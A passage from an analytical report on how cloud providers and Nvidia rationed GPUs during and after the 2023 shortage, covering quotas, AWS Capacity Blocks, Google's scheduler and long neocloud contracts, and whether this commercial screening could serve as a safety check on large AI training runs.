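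Nvidia also had a reason to hold back from its largest customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all developing their own AI chips, and Gardizy reported in *Why Nvidia Aids Cloud Rivals of AWS, Google and Microsoft* that Nvidia responded by helping two smaller cloud companies. CoreWeave benefited most visibly. It had no chip of its own, Nvidia had invested in it, and it was the first cloud to launch H100s. Brannin McBee, a co-founder, said in VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* that leading AI laboratories had been using CoreWeave's H100s since April, while Google's customers would have to wait until the last quarter of the year. McBee was promoting his own company, but Google had indeed only begun a private preview in May. Pascal estimated that customers had booked 35,000 to 40,000 H100s at CoreWeave, not all of them installed yet, and that Google Cloud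 had about 25,000.

Microsoft made the same complaint more formally, telling the Competition and Markets Authority that Nvidia was promoting new cloud companies by ensuring that they got chips. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, since the authority was investigating Microsoft's own market power. Pascal says it is speculation that Nvidia penalized clouds with competing chips, and the one cloud executive quoted as agreeing with the idea also calls it speculation. Gardizy and Holmes report in *Nvidia Muscles Into Cloud Services, Rankling AWS* that Nvidia also proposed leasing Nvidia-powered servers inside the clouds' data centers and renting them to AI developers, and that its leverage grew as the talks went on. Oracle, Azure and Google Cloud joined the program, but AWS was not among the launch partners.

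Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in February 2024, "We allocate fairly" (Robison 2024, *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*). Robison thought Huang needed customers to believe this, because those who suspected favoritism might order more than they needed or switch to AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Huang also said that Nvidia tried not to allocate chips unnecessarily, and asked why it should supply a data center that wasn't ready (Insider Monkey, *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). The head of a data-center company said in Business Insider's *Nvidia is throwing its weight around* that Nvidia would not ship GPUs to customers who couldn't certify that they had somewhere to put them.

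Allocating chips by readiness is easier to defend than allocating them by pedigree, because chips in a warehouse go unused, but it still favors companies that already have buildings and electricity. In Pascal's summary, buyers who committed to a bigger deal, paid more up front and looked like a low risk would get larger allocations than others.

### The clouds' own products

The cloud companies then had to decide how many of their chips to keep for themselves. In March 2023 Microsoft was running a GPT-4 chatbot in Bing and preparing GPT-4 tools for Office. *Microsoft Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams*, by Holmes and McLaughlin, reported that the company limited other internal teams' access to hardware so that these two products would have enough. One of Pascal's anonymous sources said that employees had to queue for GPUs as if for a university mainframe in the 1970s. Most of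 Azure's H100s were going to OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested. Azure had been short of servers of all kinds even before ChatGPT, with more than two dozen data centers running low in 2022, according to McLaughlin.

Microsoft also rented GPUs from other companies. It told the Competition and Markets Authority that it had signed agreements with CoreWeave in February 2023, with Lambda in April and with Oracle in May. A start-up that couldn't get H100s from Azure would naturally have tried those three next, where it would have competed with Microsoft for GPUs.

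Google was in a better position in April because it also rents out its own AI chips, called TPUs, and it said it could meet nearly all its customers' demand. TPUs didn't help customers who needed Nvidia's chips. VentureBeat also quotes Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia executive, who denied there was a GPU shortage as such and said cloud companies were struggling largely because they had already sold their capacity. This made little difference to newcomers, since that capacity was committed to other customers for the next few years.

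### Which customers got the rest

Sharon Zhou, who runs the start-up Lamini, said in Mint's *The AI Boom Runs on Chips but Their Supply Trails Demand* (2023): "Because there is a shortage, it's about who you know." Earlier that year, start-ups trying to rent from Oracle were suddenly told that Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI, had taken much of its spare capacity. His new company had no product and no record as a cloud customer, but Oracle already knew who he was.

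Investment could also secure chips. The Competition and Markets Authority found that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers often gave the developers access to scarce computing. In June 2023 Inflection said it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia and others, and had acquired 22,000 H100s. Its chief executive planned to spend at least 95% of the money on GPUs, so some of Inflection's investors were also its suppliers, directly or through a cloud. The 22,000 H100s could do almost 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

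Smaller companies had less to offer. *How is the global run on AI hardware affecting startups?* (Smith, 2023) contrasted Mistral, a French start-up that told investors it had negotiated competitive deals with cloud providers, with BeyondMath, a Cambridge company that trains models on physics equations. Companies like BeyondMath could get about $250,000 of free credits from Google's and AWS's start-up programs if they had a venture capital fund as a shareholder, enough to rent about 24 H100s for 90 days at CoreWeave's price. After that, they had to find a provider with room, and BeyondMath's co-founder said many were "maxed out" for at least a month. Both the credits and the negotiated deals therefore depended on a company already having investors.

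Microsoft's support staff have since put the preference for established customers in writing. In January 2025, Microsoft automatically rejected quota requests from a start-up that wanted one basic GPU machine to simulate magnetic materials. A moderator on the company's forum explained that "existing customers may be prioritized over newly created subscriptions" where demand was high, and that a rejection means the machine isn't available to that subscription in that region at the time (Miranda 2025, *Issues with GPU VM Quota Increase on Azure Startup Founders Program*). Azure therefore uses quota decisions partly to ration capacity, and may refuse a new customer a machine that an established one could still get.

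Another moderator gave similar advice that June to a customer who had a quota of zero and had asked for ten GPUs (Tim, 2025, *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*). The moderator said the customer should apply one to three months ahead and would have a better chance with an Enterprise Agreement, Microsoft's contract for large organizations. Both answers came well after the 2023 shortage, so they don't prove that Azure followed the same rule then. But they fit Sivulka's experience and what Pascal heard, and *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* (Holmes, Gardizy and Palazzolo) describes cloud providers again favoring their own teams and bigger customers in a later shortage.

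Customers whom the clouds turned away could sometimes get GPUs through an intermediary. Index Ventures, an investment firm, arranged for Oracle to supply its youngest portfolio companies with H100s and older A100s for free. *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* (Palazzolo, 2023) reported that other investors also used chips to win over start-ups. Two founders in San Francisco secured 512 H100s after sending hundreds of emails, and planned to rent them out in small amounts. Hundreds of founders, students and research groups replied to their announcement. In arrangements like these, the original provider may know only the intermediary, so its checks may not cover whoever is training the model. But 512 H100s are less than a sixth of the number needed to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days.

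### What the selection screened for

The shortage stopped even some people who needed little computing capacity. Eric Jonas, who had left the University of Chicago to start a drug discovery company, needed 64 GPUs for six hours at a time, which would have cost about $1,800 a session at CoreWeave's price. "There is literally no capacity," he said, and started calling in favors from friends at equipment vendors and trading firms.

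Jonas was a credible scientist with a harmless project and presumably the means to pay, but he had no sizable existing account, could not offer a long contract and was not famous. Musk and Inflection had money and fame, and Inflection alone got more than 300 times as many GPUs as Jonas requested. A rule that accepts them and rejects him is a fair way to identify valuable customers, but it does little to identify who would train a dangerous model.

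The selection even favored training new language models, the activity that would get the most scrutiny in a safety screen. Pascal found that almost all neocloud customers with hundreds or thousands of H100s were working on large language models, and most were little-known start-ups training new ones from scratch. They signed three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for what Pascal estimated was a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. The upper figure looks too high, since $50 million would rent only about 1,000 H100s for three years even at Voltage Park's price. Still, little-known companies could get large clusters during the shortage if they could commit that much money.

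Nvidia also sold to buyers who worried the US government. US export rules at the time barred ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, from buying ordinary H100s, but Patel and colleagues reported that it was supposedly ordering more than $1 billion worth of A800s and H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were trying to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs.

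Neither Pascal's informants nor the founders who spoke to the press in 2023 describe a provider refusing capacity because of what a customer meant to train. These accounts don't rule out such refusals, because a sales team that disliked a project could simply say it was out of H100s, and the customer would have had no reason to doubt it. Pascal's informants did include people on the selling side, who talked freely about brand names, deposits, investment ties and rivalry with Nvidia but didn't mention judging whether a model would be safe.

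## From late 2023: reserved capacity and long contracts

Customers who signed for three years were getting hundreds of H100s in 2023, while Eric Jonas couldn't rent 64 GPUs for six hours. In late 2023 AWS and Google began selling reservations for days or weeks, and AWS has since extended its reservations to half a year. A customer who pays for the whole period in advance can't leave an unpaid bill, so the provider has less reason to care about billing history. A three-year contract usually leaves most of the price unpaid at the start, so the provider will want to know whether the customer can pay the rest.

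### Capacity Blocks at AWS

AWS's short reservations, called Capacity Blocks, each cover a set number of servers between fixed dates. When AWS (2023) announced them on November 1, 2023, a block could last up to 14 days and contain up to 64 servers, or 512 H100s. Customers could book up to eight weeks ahead.

To buy a block, the customer enters the type and number of servers, the length of the booking and a range of dates. AWS shows the cheapest block that fits, if it has one, and the customer can buy it on the website. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, the company charges the full price within 12 hours and releases the servers if the payment fails. The customer can't cancel, move or split the block. Half an hour before the block ends, AWS starts shutting down anything still running to clean the servers for the next customer.

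AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives a US rate of $5.191 per H100-hour, in force until an update planned for October 2026. (InfoQ (2026) reported an earlier increase that January.) At that rate, the shortest possible block of 64 H100s costs

64 × 24 × $5.191 ≈ $7,973.

The one-day minimum would have been expensive for Jonas, who needed only six hours at a time, but he would have known when he was getting the GPUs.

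Blocks have become much longer. In 2024, AWS raised the maximum to six months and let customers start a block within minutes (*Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions*). AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* currently requires blocks longer than 14 days to last a whole number of weeks, up to 182 days. A customer can hold several blocks with up to 256 servers between them. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, that cap applies on any given date to all the accounts in the customer's "organization", AWS's term for a group of accounts under common management. When AWS opened the service to its US government regions in June 2026, it repeated that customers could book up to eight weeks ahead, for up to six months, with up to 64 servers per block (AWS, 2026).

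The table shows how much training these limits allow, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization.

| Reservation | H100s | Longest period | Most computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block at the 2023 launch | 512 | 14 days | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| One block now | 512 | 182 days | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| All the blocks one organization can hold | 2,048 | 182 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore fits in one block. With 64 servers it takes 57 days, rounded up to 63 because blocks are booked in whole weeks, and costs about $4 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs all 256 servers for 143 days, rounded up to 147, and costs $37.5 million. That is roughly twice the neocloud price, but the customer doesn't have to commit for more than five months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost eight times as many H100s as one organization can book, even over the full 182 days. B200s help, but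 by the CSIS conversion, 256 servers of them could still do only about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time.

A real customer may not reach these upper limits. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would need all four blocks to work as one cluster. AWS places the servers within a block close together on a fast network, but it doesn't promise that the four blocks will be near one another. AWS also warns that it doesn't offer 64-server blocks of every machine type in every region. Even where it does, a customer can buy only what is on sale that day.

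### Prepaid servers still need a quota

The servers in a Capacity Block, which customers pay for in advance, don't count toward a customer's on-demand quota. Blocks have their own quotas, which also start at zero. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Types* lists a default of 0 vCPUs for blocks of H100 and H200 servers, both for a single account and for an organization. AWS Fundamentals, an independent site with a copy of AWS's quota list, shows the same default for B200, B300 and GB200 blocks.

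The customer has to request a quota increase before buying. Classmethod's *キャパシティブロック予約を利用して P5 系 インスタンスを起動する際に、考慮する制限値を教えてください* (2024), a support note from a Japanese company that helps businesses use AWS, gives 1,920 vCPUs as the minimum quota for ten H100 servers. At 192 vCPUs per server, 256 servers need 49,152.

These quotas are tighter than the on-demand ones in two ways. AWS counts the blocks in all of an organization's accounts together, so a customer can't get around the quota by adding accounts to the organization. AWS also sets separate quotas for H100, H200 and B200 blocks, so approval for H100s doesn't cover B200s.

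It is less clear how AWS decides. On AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, a user asked about an error message saying that the account's limits were "not sufficient to use EC2 Capacity Blocks". Both replies advised requesting an increase, but neither explained how AWS would decide. *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026) gives more detail. It is a set of instructions for an AI assistant, published on AWS's site for start-ups, and covers quotas for on-demand servers, Spot servers and Capacity Blocks. Jamison writes that AWS approves most requests within 15 minutes to 48 hours, attributes refusals to "insufficient usage history or excessive increase", and advises customers who are refused to ask for less or send AWS a business case.

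Jamison treats the three kinds of quota together, so the guide doesn't establish that billing history counts as much for a prepaid block as for on-demand servers. AWS has less to lose on a block, so reviewers could reasonably be more generous. But AWS would still have reasons for caution. Someone could pay for a block with a stolen card, and the card's owner may not dispute the charge until the servers have run for weeks. A customer who types an extra zero by mistake can't cancel the order. And without a limit, one buyer could take every available block.

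A new customer who can pay therefore probably gets servers through a Capacity Block more easily than the same number on demand. This is a guess based on the incentives, because AWS doesn't publish how many requests it approves.

### Which chips a customer can start on demand

A customer with enough quota can start an H100 server on demand at AWS whenever one is free. Newer chips are harder to get on demand.

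| Chip and AWS machine | Without a Capacity Block | Capacity Block price per GPU-hour in most US regions |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (P5) | On demand | $5.19 |
| H200 (P5en) | On demand | $6.87 |
| B200 (P6-B200) | On demand, but often none free | $12.36 |
| B300 (P6-B300) | Through an account manager | $14.04 |
| GB200 (P6e-GB200) | Launched through Capacity Blocks | $10.58 (Dallas only) |
| GB300 (P6e-GB300) | Through a sales representative | Not listed |

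AWS has tended to offer new chips by reservation first. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P5e instances are generally available via EC2 Capacity Blocks* (2024) announced its first H200 servers on those terms. The B200 followed in May 2025, also only through Capacity Blocks. Three weeks later, AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) extended Savings Plans to the B200. These plans give customers a discount for committing to spend a certain amount per hour for one or three years, but they don't reserve any hardware. A user on AWS re:Post later asked whether B200s still required a Capacity Block. According to the accepted answer, customers could start them on demand, but attempts often failed with the error "Insufficient capacity".

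Customers who want the most powerful machines may have to talk to a salesperson or account manager. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025) offered Capacity Blocks and Savings Plans but directed customers who wanted an on-demand reservation to their account manager. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e-GB300 UltraServers accelerated by NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* (2025) listed contacting a sales representative as the only way to get started. A salesperson can ask who the customer is and what the machines are for, but the main reason for this step is probably to ration scarce hardware.

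Google Cloud offers standard on-demand quota for chips up to the H100, but not for newer ones. Access on Azure depends on both quota and free capacity, which Microsoft checks separately.

### Google's scheduler and Azure's reservations

Google responded to the shortage with the Dynamic Workload Scheduler, which has two modes. In flex-start mode, the customer joins a queue. Google Cloud's *Use Dynamic Workload Scheduler* explains, for data-processing jobs, that if a region has run out of GPUs, the scheduler holds the request instead of returning an error, then starts the whole cluster at once when it has found enough machines. This matters for training because a job designed for the whole cluster can't begin on half of it. The customer gives up control over the start date but doesn't have to keep resubmitting the request.

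Calendar mode is closer to a Capacity Block. The customer looks up when machines will be free and requests a number of them for a set period. Customers can see GPU availability up to 60 days ahead, according to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*, which is about the same notice as at AWS. If Google approves the request, it creates the reservation on the chosen date and deletes it at the end of the period. Reservations for Google's own TPU chips can last from one to 90 days, according to *Request a short-term reservation using calendar mode*. If GPUs have the same limit, a 90-day training run would just fit into one reservation.

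Google Cloud's published limits have allowed a single scheduler request to create up to 1,000 machines on its service for running software in containers. With eight H100s in each, that would be 8,000 GPUs, enough for about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. But this is a software limit, and Google may never have that many GPUs free for one customer in one place.

Customers again need quota first. Google Cloud's *Schedule training jobs based on resource availability* tells customers of its managed training service to raise their quota for "preemptible" GPUs before they submit a flex-start job, so a new customer with a quota of zero can't join the queue. "Preemptible" means that Google may interrupt the GPUs, which is misleading here because Google doesn't interrupt flex-start jobs.

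For large clusters, customers may also need a contact at the cloud provider. Google Cloud's *Consumption options* distinguishes ordinary reservations from "densely allocated" ones, in which the machines are close together. A 10²⁵ FLOP training run needs a dense reservation. Customers could request dense H200 and B200 machines through a documented procedure, but they had to contact Google's technical account managers for dense H100 machines.

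Azure's capacity reservations require much less commitment. A customer chooses a machine type, a location and a quantity, and Azure holds that capacity for as long as the customer keeps paying. Customers can delete a reservation at any time, and they pay pay-as-you-go rates rather than a large sum in advance. Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation* therefore requires the same quota for a reservation as for running the machines, and the quota also limits the reservation's size. Microsoft gives customers a credit if reserved capacity is unavailable for long enough. In its example, 55 minutes of unavailability in a month earns a 10% credit, while 15 minutes earns nothing.

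Microsoft offers these reservations only for some machines. In March 2024, Tarannum91 (2024), a Microsoft employee, announced a preview for several specialized families, including the NC series of GPU machines. The announcement didn't mention the ND series, which contains Azure's eight-H100 training servers. So at least then, a customer who wanted to reserve a large training cluster would have needed another arrangement with Microsoft.

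AWS has a similar product, Capacity Reservations, alongside Capacity Blocks. AWS charges by the second for reserved machines, whether or not the customer uses them (*Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*). A customer who reserves 20 machines and uses 15 pays for 20. An open-ended reservation like this can keep a cluster available between jobs, but it doesn't help a customer if the provider has already refused them a quota.

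### A three-year contract for 1,024 H100s

Neoclouds such as CoreWeave sell much of their capacity through take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for the reserved hardware even if it goes unused. The provider and the customer negotiate the number of GPUs, the price, the starting date and the deposit, instead of using a web form with a maximum size. They may sign before the GPUs exist.

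Suppose a customer wants 1,024 H100s, which is 128 servers, at $2.50 an hour for three years. Three years have 26,280 hours, so the contract costs

1,024 × $2.50 × 26,280 ≈ $67.3 million.

If the provider asks for 20% in advance, the customer pays about $13.5 million at signing and owes another $53.8 million, or $1.5 million a month if the deposit reduces every bill equally. Booking the same number of H100s at AWS for 182 days would cost $23.2 million, due in full within 12 hours. A three-year contract can therefore require less cash upfront than a half-year booking, although the customer owes far more in total.

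This cluster could do about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and would reach 10²⁵ after 286 days. To finish a 10²⁵ run in 90 days, the customer would need 3,250 H100s. The GPU-hours for that run would cost $17.6 million at $2.50 each, but a three-year contract for the same GPUs would cost $214 million. For a 10²⁶ run, the contract would cost $2.1 billion, with a deposit of $427 million.

Take-or-pay contracts suit companies that will keep training or serving models for years. A group that wants to train one model and stop would pay for about twelve times as much computing as it needed, unless the contract let it rent out the remaining time. The length of the contract makes such a project uneconomic, so no reviewer has to reject the group.

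The provider also takes a risk, because it has to buy or finance the servers at the start and may not recover the cost if the customer fails. Suppose this customer goes bankrupt after one year, when H100 rents have fallen to $1.50 an hour. The remaining two years were worth $44.9 million under the contract, and the provider can now rent the same GPUs to others for $26.9 million. The unused part of the deposit is about $9 million, which covers half of the $18 million difference. The provider loses the other half, plus whatever it would have earned while the GPUs sat idle.

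A provider can reduce that loss by asking for a larger deposit, a guarantee from a parent company or proof that investors have committed the money. It will also want to limit early cancellation, since a customer who could leave without penalty would do so as soon as rents fell. It may want a say in who takes over the GPUs if the customer resells them, because the customer's ability to pay then depends partly on someone the provider never checked.

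### Paying in advance or proving who you are

Prosecutors described deferred billing in both the Parks and Ho cases. Neither scheme would have worked if the provider had required payment in advance, except to the extent that stolen cards could have covered it.

It is much less of an obstacle for a group that has the money. The largest set of H100 Capacity Blocks an organization can hold, 256 servers for 182 days, costs $46.4 million in most US regions. A customer who can pay that is rich or has rich backers, but the payment doesn't reveal its intentions. AWS learns only the number of GPUs, the dates, the ordinary account details and whatever the customer wrote in its quota request.

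A reservation lets the provider work out the most computing a customer will be able to use, in some cases eight weeks before the servers start, whereas an on-demand bill only shows how much the customer used afterwards. A provider could therefore ask about every booking large enough for a 10²⁵ FLOP run in time to act on the answers. It would have to add up a customer's separate blocks, but AWS already does that to enforce the 256-server cap.

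A provider learns more about a customer when they negotiate a contract. Someone has to sign it on behalf of a legal entity, and for a debt of $53.8 million the provider will want to see accounts, bank references or the names of investors. Fake students like the ones Parks invented would be unlikely to pass these checks. But a provider checks credit to find out whether the customer will keep paying, so a well-funded company with a dangerous project would pass, and an honest laboratory that might run out of money in a year could fail.

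A customer can also avoid some of the scrutiny by paying more upfront. A larger deposit reduces the provider's potential loss, so the provider needs to know less about the customer's finances. If a customer offered the full $67.3 million at signing, the provider would have little commercial reason to look at its accounts. The provider would still need to name a customer in the contract, but that could be a company registered the month before.

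## 2023 and 2024: the argument that rationing screens large training runs

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023), published while H100s were still scarce, proposed that the US government make cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers, as banks must do under know-your-customer rules. One difficulty was that a customer's computation adds up gradually, so a provider might not know in advance who would pass a legal threshold. Egan and Heim answered that, in practice, cloud companies already know about large orders before training starts, because a customer who wants thousands of GPUs usually has to talk to a sales team. They added that scarcity forces customers to ask for GPUs early, that developers want them in one connected cluster, and that orders this large cost tens of millions of dollars.

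If they are right, rationing might work as a safety screen even without a law. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of linked GPUs. Egan and Heim state this, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000.
2. Few providers have that many. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, state this, and Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume there are fewer than ten.
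3. No provider rents them to an unknown account without negotiating first. None of these authors goes that far. Egan and Heim write only that orders of this size "usually" require negotiations with sales teams.
4. Providers therefore already know their largest customers. This is Egan and Heim's own conclusion.
5. Providers could refuse those customers. Heim and colleagues call cutting off an account "highly feasible" and note that providers already do it.

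Even if all five are true, they show only that providers could screen their customers for safety. For rationing to do so, providers would also have to refuse customers who would train a dangerous model, or those customers would have to stay away to avoid identifying themselves. Neither paper claims that this happens. Both cite what providers already know as a reason a legal duty would be practical, and Egan and Heim point out that US providers had no obligation to verify who their customers were. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that providers probably collect some information about large customers, but calls this "informal awareness" and considers it insufficient.

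### Few providers, and no sale without negotiation

The number of possible sellers has probably grown since 2023. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, but other customers led the growth. The price survey of October 2026 found 34 providers advertising H100s. Many of them probably couldn't supply the 32,500 H100s in one cluster needed for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so "fewer than ten" may still be right at that scale. That assumption is riskier for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which needs a tenth as many chips.

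The premise about negotiation has also weakened. Egan and Heim wrote just before AWS introduced Capacity Blocks, which let an organization with enough quota book up to 2,048 H100s on a website. AWS examines the customer to some extent when it reviews a quota request, but the two sides do not negotiate. The premise still holds at AWS for a 10²⁶ run, which needs far more than 2,048 H100s.

The largest customers are well known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five leading developers, some of which mainly rent their computing. An informal screen would matter more for smaller, little-known customers that can still pay for a few thousand GPUs.

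### What providers know about a large customer

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers. They found that providers already hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses they connect from. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly fake the number and type of GPUs they rent or the hours they use them, because the provider measures these itself. Providers also monitor power use and traffic between servers for maintenance. A customer can disguise those patterns, but doing so will probably make the training less efficient.

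The GPU-hours on a bill give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total computation may be two to four times the final run's, because it includes experiments and revisions.

Heim and colleagues expect any one provider to have only a few customers who could train a frontier model. In their example, a 10²⁶ FLOP run requires 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization, but at Nvidia's rating for 16-bit arithmetic, about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that used 60,000 as its cutoff would therefore miss some customers who could complete the run.

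It is harder to tell what the GPUs are doing. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software used measurements of GPU activity to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a cloud company would encounter. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each alarm led to a government report. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means to do so.

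Providers therefore know the size of an order much more reliably than they know who is behind it. When the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers, it said it believed many cloud companies already collected the information it wanted. *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, suggests that this belief may be "a pious hope".

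### Objections and replies

A sales team mainly wants to know whether the customer will pay, so a rich company with a dangerous project would pass its checks. Egan and Heim acknowledge this motive and suggest that it may already lead cloud companies to run something like a know-your-customer check. The check at least leaves a record that a government could use for a safety review. Under their scheme, the provider would also ask for a short project description and compare it with how the customer uses the GPUs, though they concede that such descriptions are hard to verify.

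Customers can also divide their demand. Heim and colleagues think a provider can detect this fairly easily if all the GPUs are its own. A developer could instead split a run among several companies, but they point out that each new generation of models typically takes about ten times as much computation as the last. If a legal threshold were just above the largest existing models, the developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one.

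An informal screen has no such threshold, so its effect depends on the largest order a new customer can place without much scrutiny. Suppose every provider allowed a new customer 2,048 H100s, AWS's current cap for Capacity Blocks. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then require 16 providers, which is probably more than a customer could find, while a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require two.

The customer could also use the providers one after another, by saving the partly trained model at one and continuing at the next. This requires no new technology, but 16 bookings of 90 days would take almost four years. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They consider a delay to three years or more effectively safe, because frontier models will have advanced by then.

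Using several providers at once is technically harder because the clusters have to exchange updates over slower links. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe methods that often reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Models trained this way had only about 10 billion parameters and performed worse than others of similar size. Still, Egan, who had co-written both earlier papers, now concluded with her colleagues that splitting a run across providers had become significantly more feasible and that work on customer identification was not keeping pace. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also questions whether frontier training will continue to need one large, detectable cluster. The customer still has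 to find and pay for about as many GPUs in total.

Seferis and Fist think regulators could probably detect split runs if providers verified their customers and reported large jobs to one another or to a central body. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) adds that this works only if each provider can recognize training that a customer has disguised.

Without such reports, a customer refused by one provider can go to others, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies exchange information with other businesses to prevent fraud and reduce credit risk, so other companies may learn that a customer used a stolen card or left a bill unpaid. There is no sign of a similar exchange about customers whose plans worried a sales team. Seferis and Fist describe reporting between providers as only partly in place,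 and antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. But during a shortage, a shared list of refusals would mostly contain people like Eric Jonas, who asked for GPUs when none were free.

Egan and Heim's claim that customers must ask in advance also depends on scarcity. A provider with a waiting list loses little by refusing a doubtful customer. One with 3,250 idle H100s gives up about $214,000 a day at the neocloud price of October 2026. Vetting customers also costs money, and Tan expects a vetting requirement to reduce providers' revenue. Heim and colleagues add that a provider with close financial ties to a developer may collude with it on false reports, because both profit from fast progress. Large orders probably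 still require contracts and credit checks when GPUs are plentiful, so the provider would still know its customer. But it would have less reason to turn the customer away, a prediction that the surplus of 2024 tested.

Finally, some dangerous work needs far fewer GPUs. Egan and Heim say their scheme would miss certain specialized models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they leave those to other safeguards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also focuses on projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and warns that its methods may not work for smaller ones. A developer can also fine-tune a published model by training it further on a smaller dataset. If fine-tuning took 1% of the computation of a 10²⁶ run, it would fit in one AWS Capacity Block.

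Tan considers 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude fewer" than it takes to train new ones. This understates what the chips can do. If they are B200s, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or about a sixth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

A screen on large runs could still be useful, because the newest capabilities will probably appear there first, giving the rest of the world a limited time to prepare. The RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls after its first demonstration, so that more and more people have reason to acquire it.

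### Four invented customers

Suppose that four customers approach a provider that has some GPUs free:

- A student with a small grant wants eight H100s for two weeks, to test a way of training language models to refuse harmful requests. At $2.74 per GPU-hour this costs about $7,400.
- A start-up with $60 million from well-known investors wants 1,024 H100s for a year to train a coding model, at a cost of $24.6 million.
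- A company with a hired director wants 3,250 H100s for 90 days, supposedly for a translation service. It will pay the full $19.2 million in advance. The provider would refuse its real owner, but doesn't know who that is. The company has rented ordinary servers for six months and paid every bill.
- A fraudster with a stolen card wants 64 H100s for a weekend to mine cryptocurrency.

| Test | Student | Funded start-up | Company hiding its owner | Fraudster |
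|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account history | Fails | Fails, but sales team takes over | Passes | Usually fails |
| Use case | Passes if a person reads it | Passes | Passes with a false story | May pass with a false story |
| Credit | May fail without a company or a commercial card | Passes | Passes by paying in advance | Passes until the card's owner complains |
| Contract negotiation | Order too small | Passes | Passes unless the provider traces the owner | Avoids it |
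| Likely result | No GPUs | Gets the GPUs | Gets the GPUs | No GPUs, or loses them within days or weeks |

Providers screen out small customers mainly by account history, which doesn't distinguish a student from a fraudster. A start-up without that history fails the same check, but its investors can get it a meeting with the provider. Use-case reviews stop few applicants who are willing to lie, as Charles Parks showed by inventing 10,000 students. A closer credit check would catch a fraudster using someone else's card, but it would also reassure the provider about a company with a hidden owner, because that company can pay.

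These results would please the provider, which has avoided a bad debt, lost a customer worth $7,400 and signed contracts worth about $44 million, but they are poor for safety. The fraudster's 64 GPUs could do about 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a 72-hour weekend, roughly 1/1,500 of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so refusing him hardly affects the risk from powerful models. Refusing the student delays some safety research. The customer with the hidden owner, the most important one for a safety screen to stop, gets enough GPUs for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

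To stop it, the provider would have to find out who owns the company. Egan and Heim propose checking anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it, and treating an unclear source of funds as a warning sign. Five front men with 20% each would fall below the 25% threshold, so the provider would have to discover who controlled them. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banks, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a client. A provider could afford that for its few largest customers, but it has little commercial reason to do it when a customer pays in advance.

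Tracing the owner wouldn't help if a respectable company trained a dangerous model. The start-up passes every later test without anyone asking what its coding model will be able to do, or how it will keep the model from being stolen or misused.

### What evidence would settle the question

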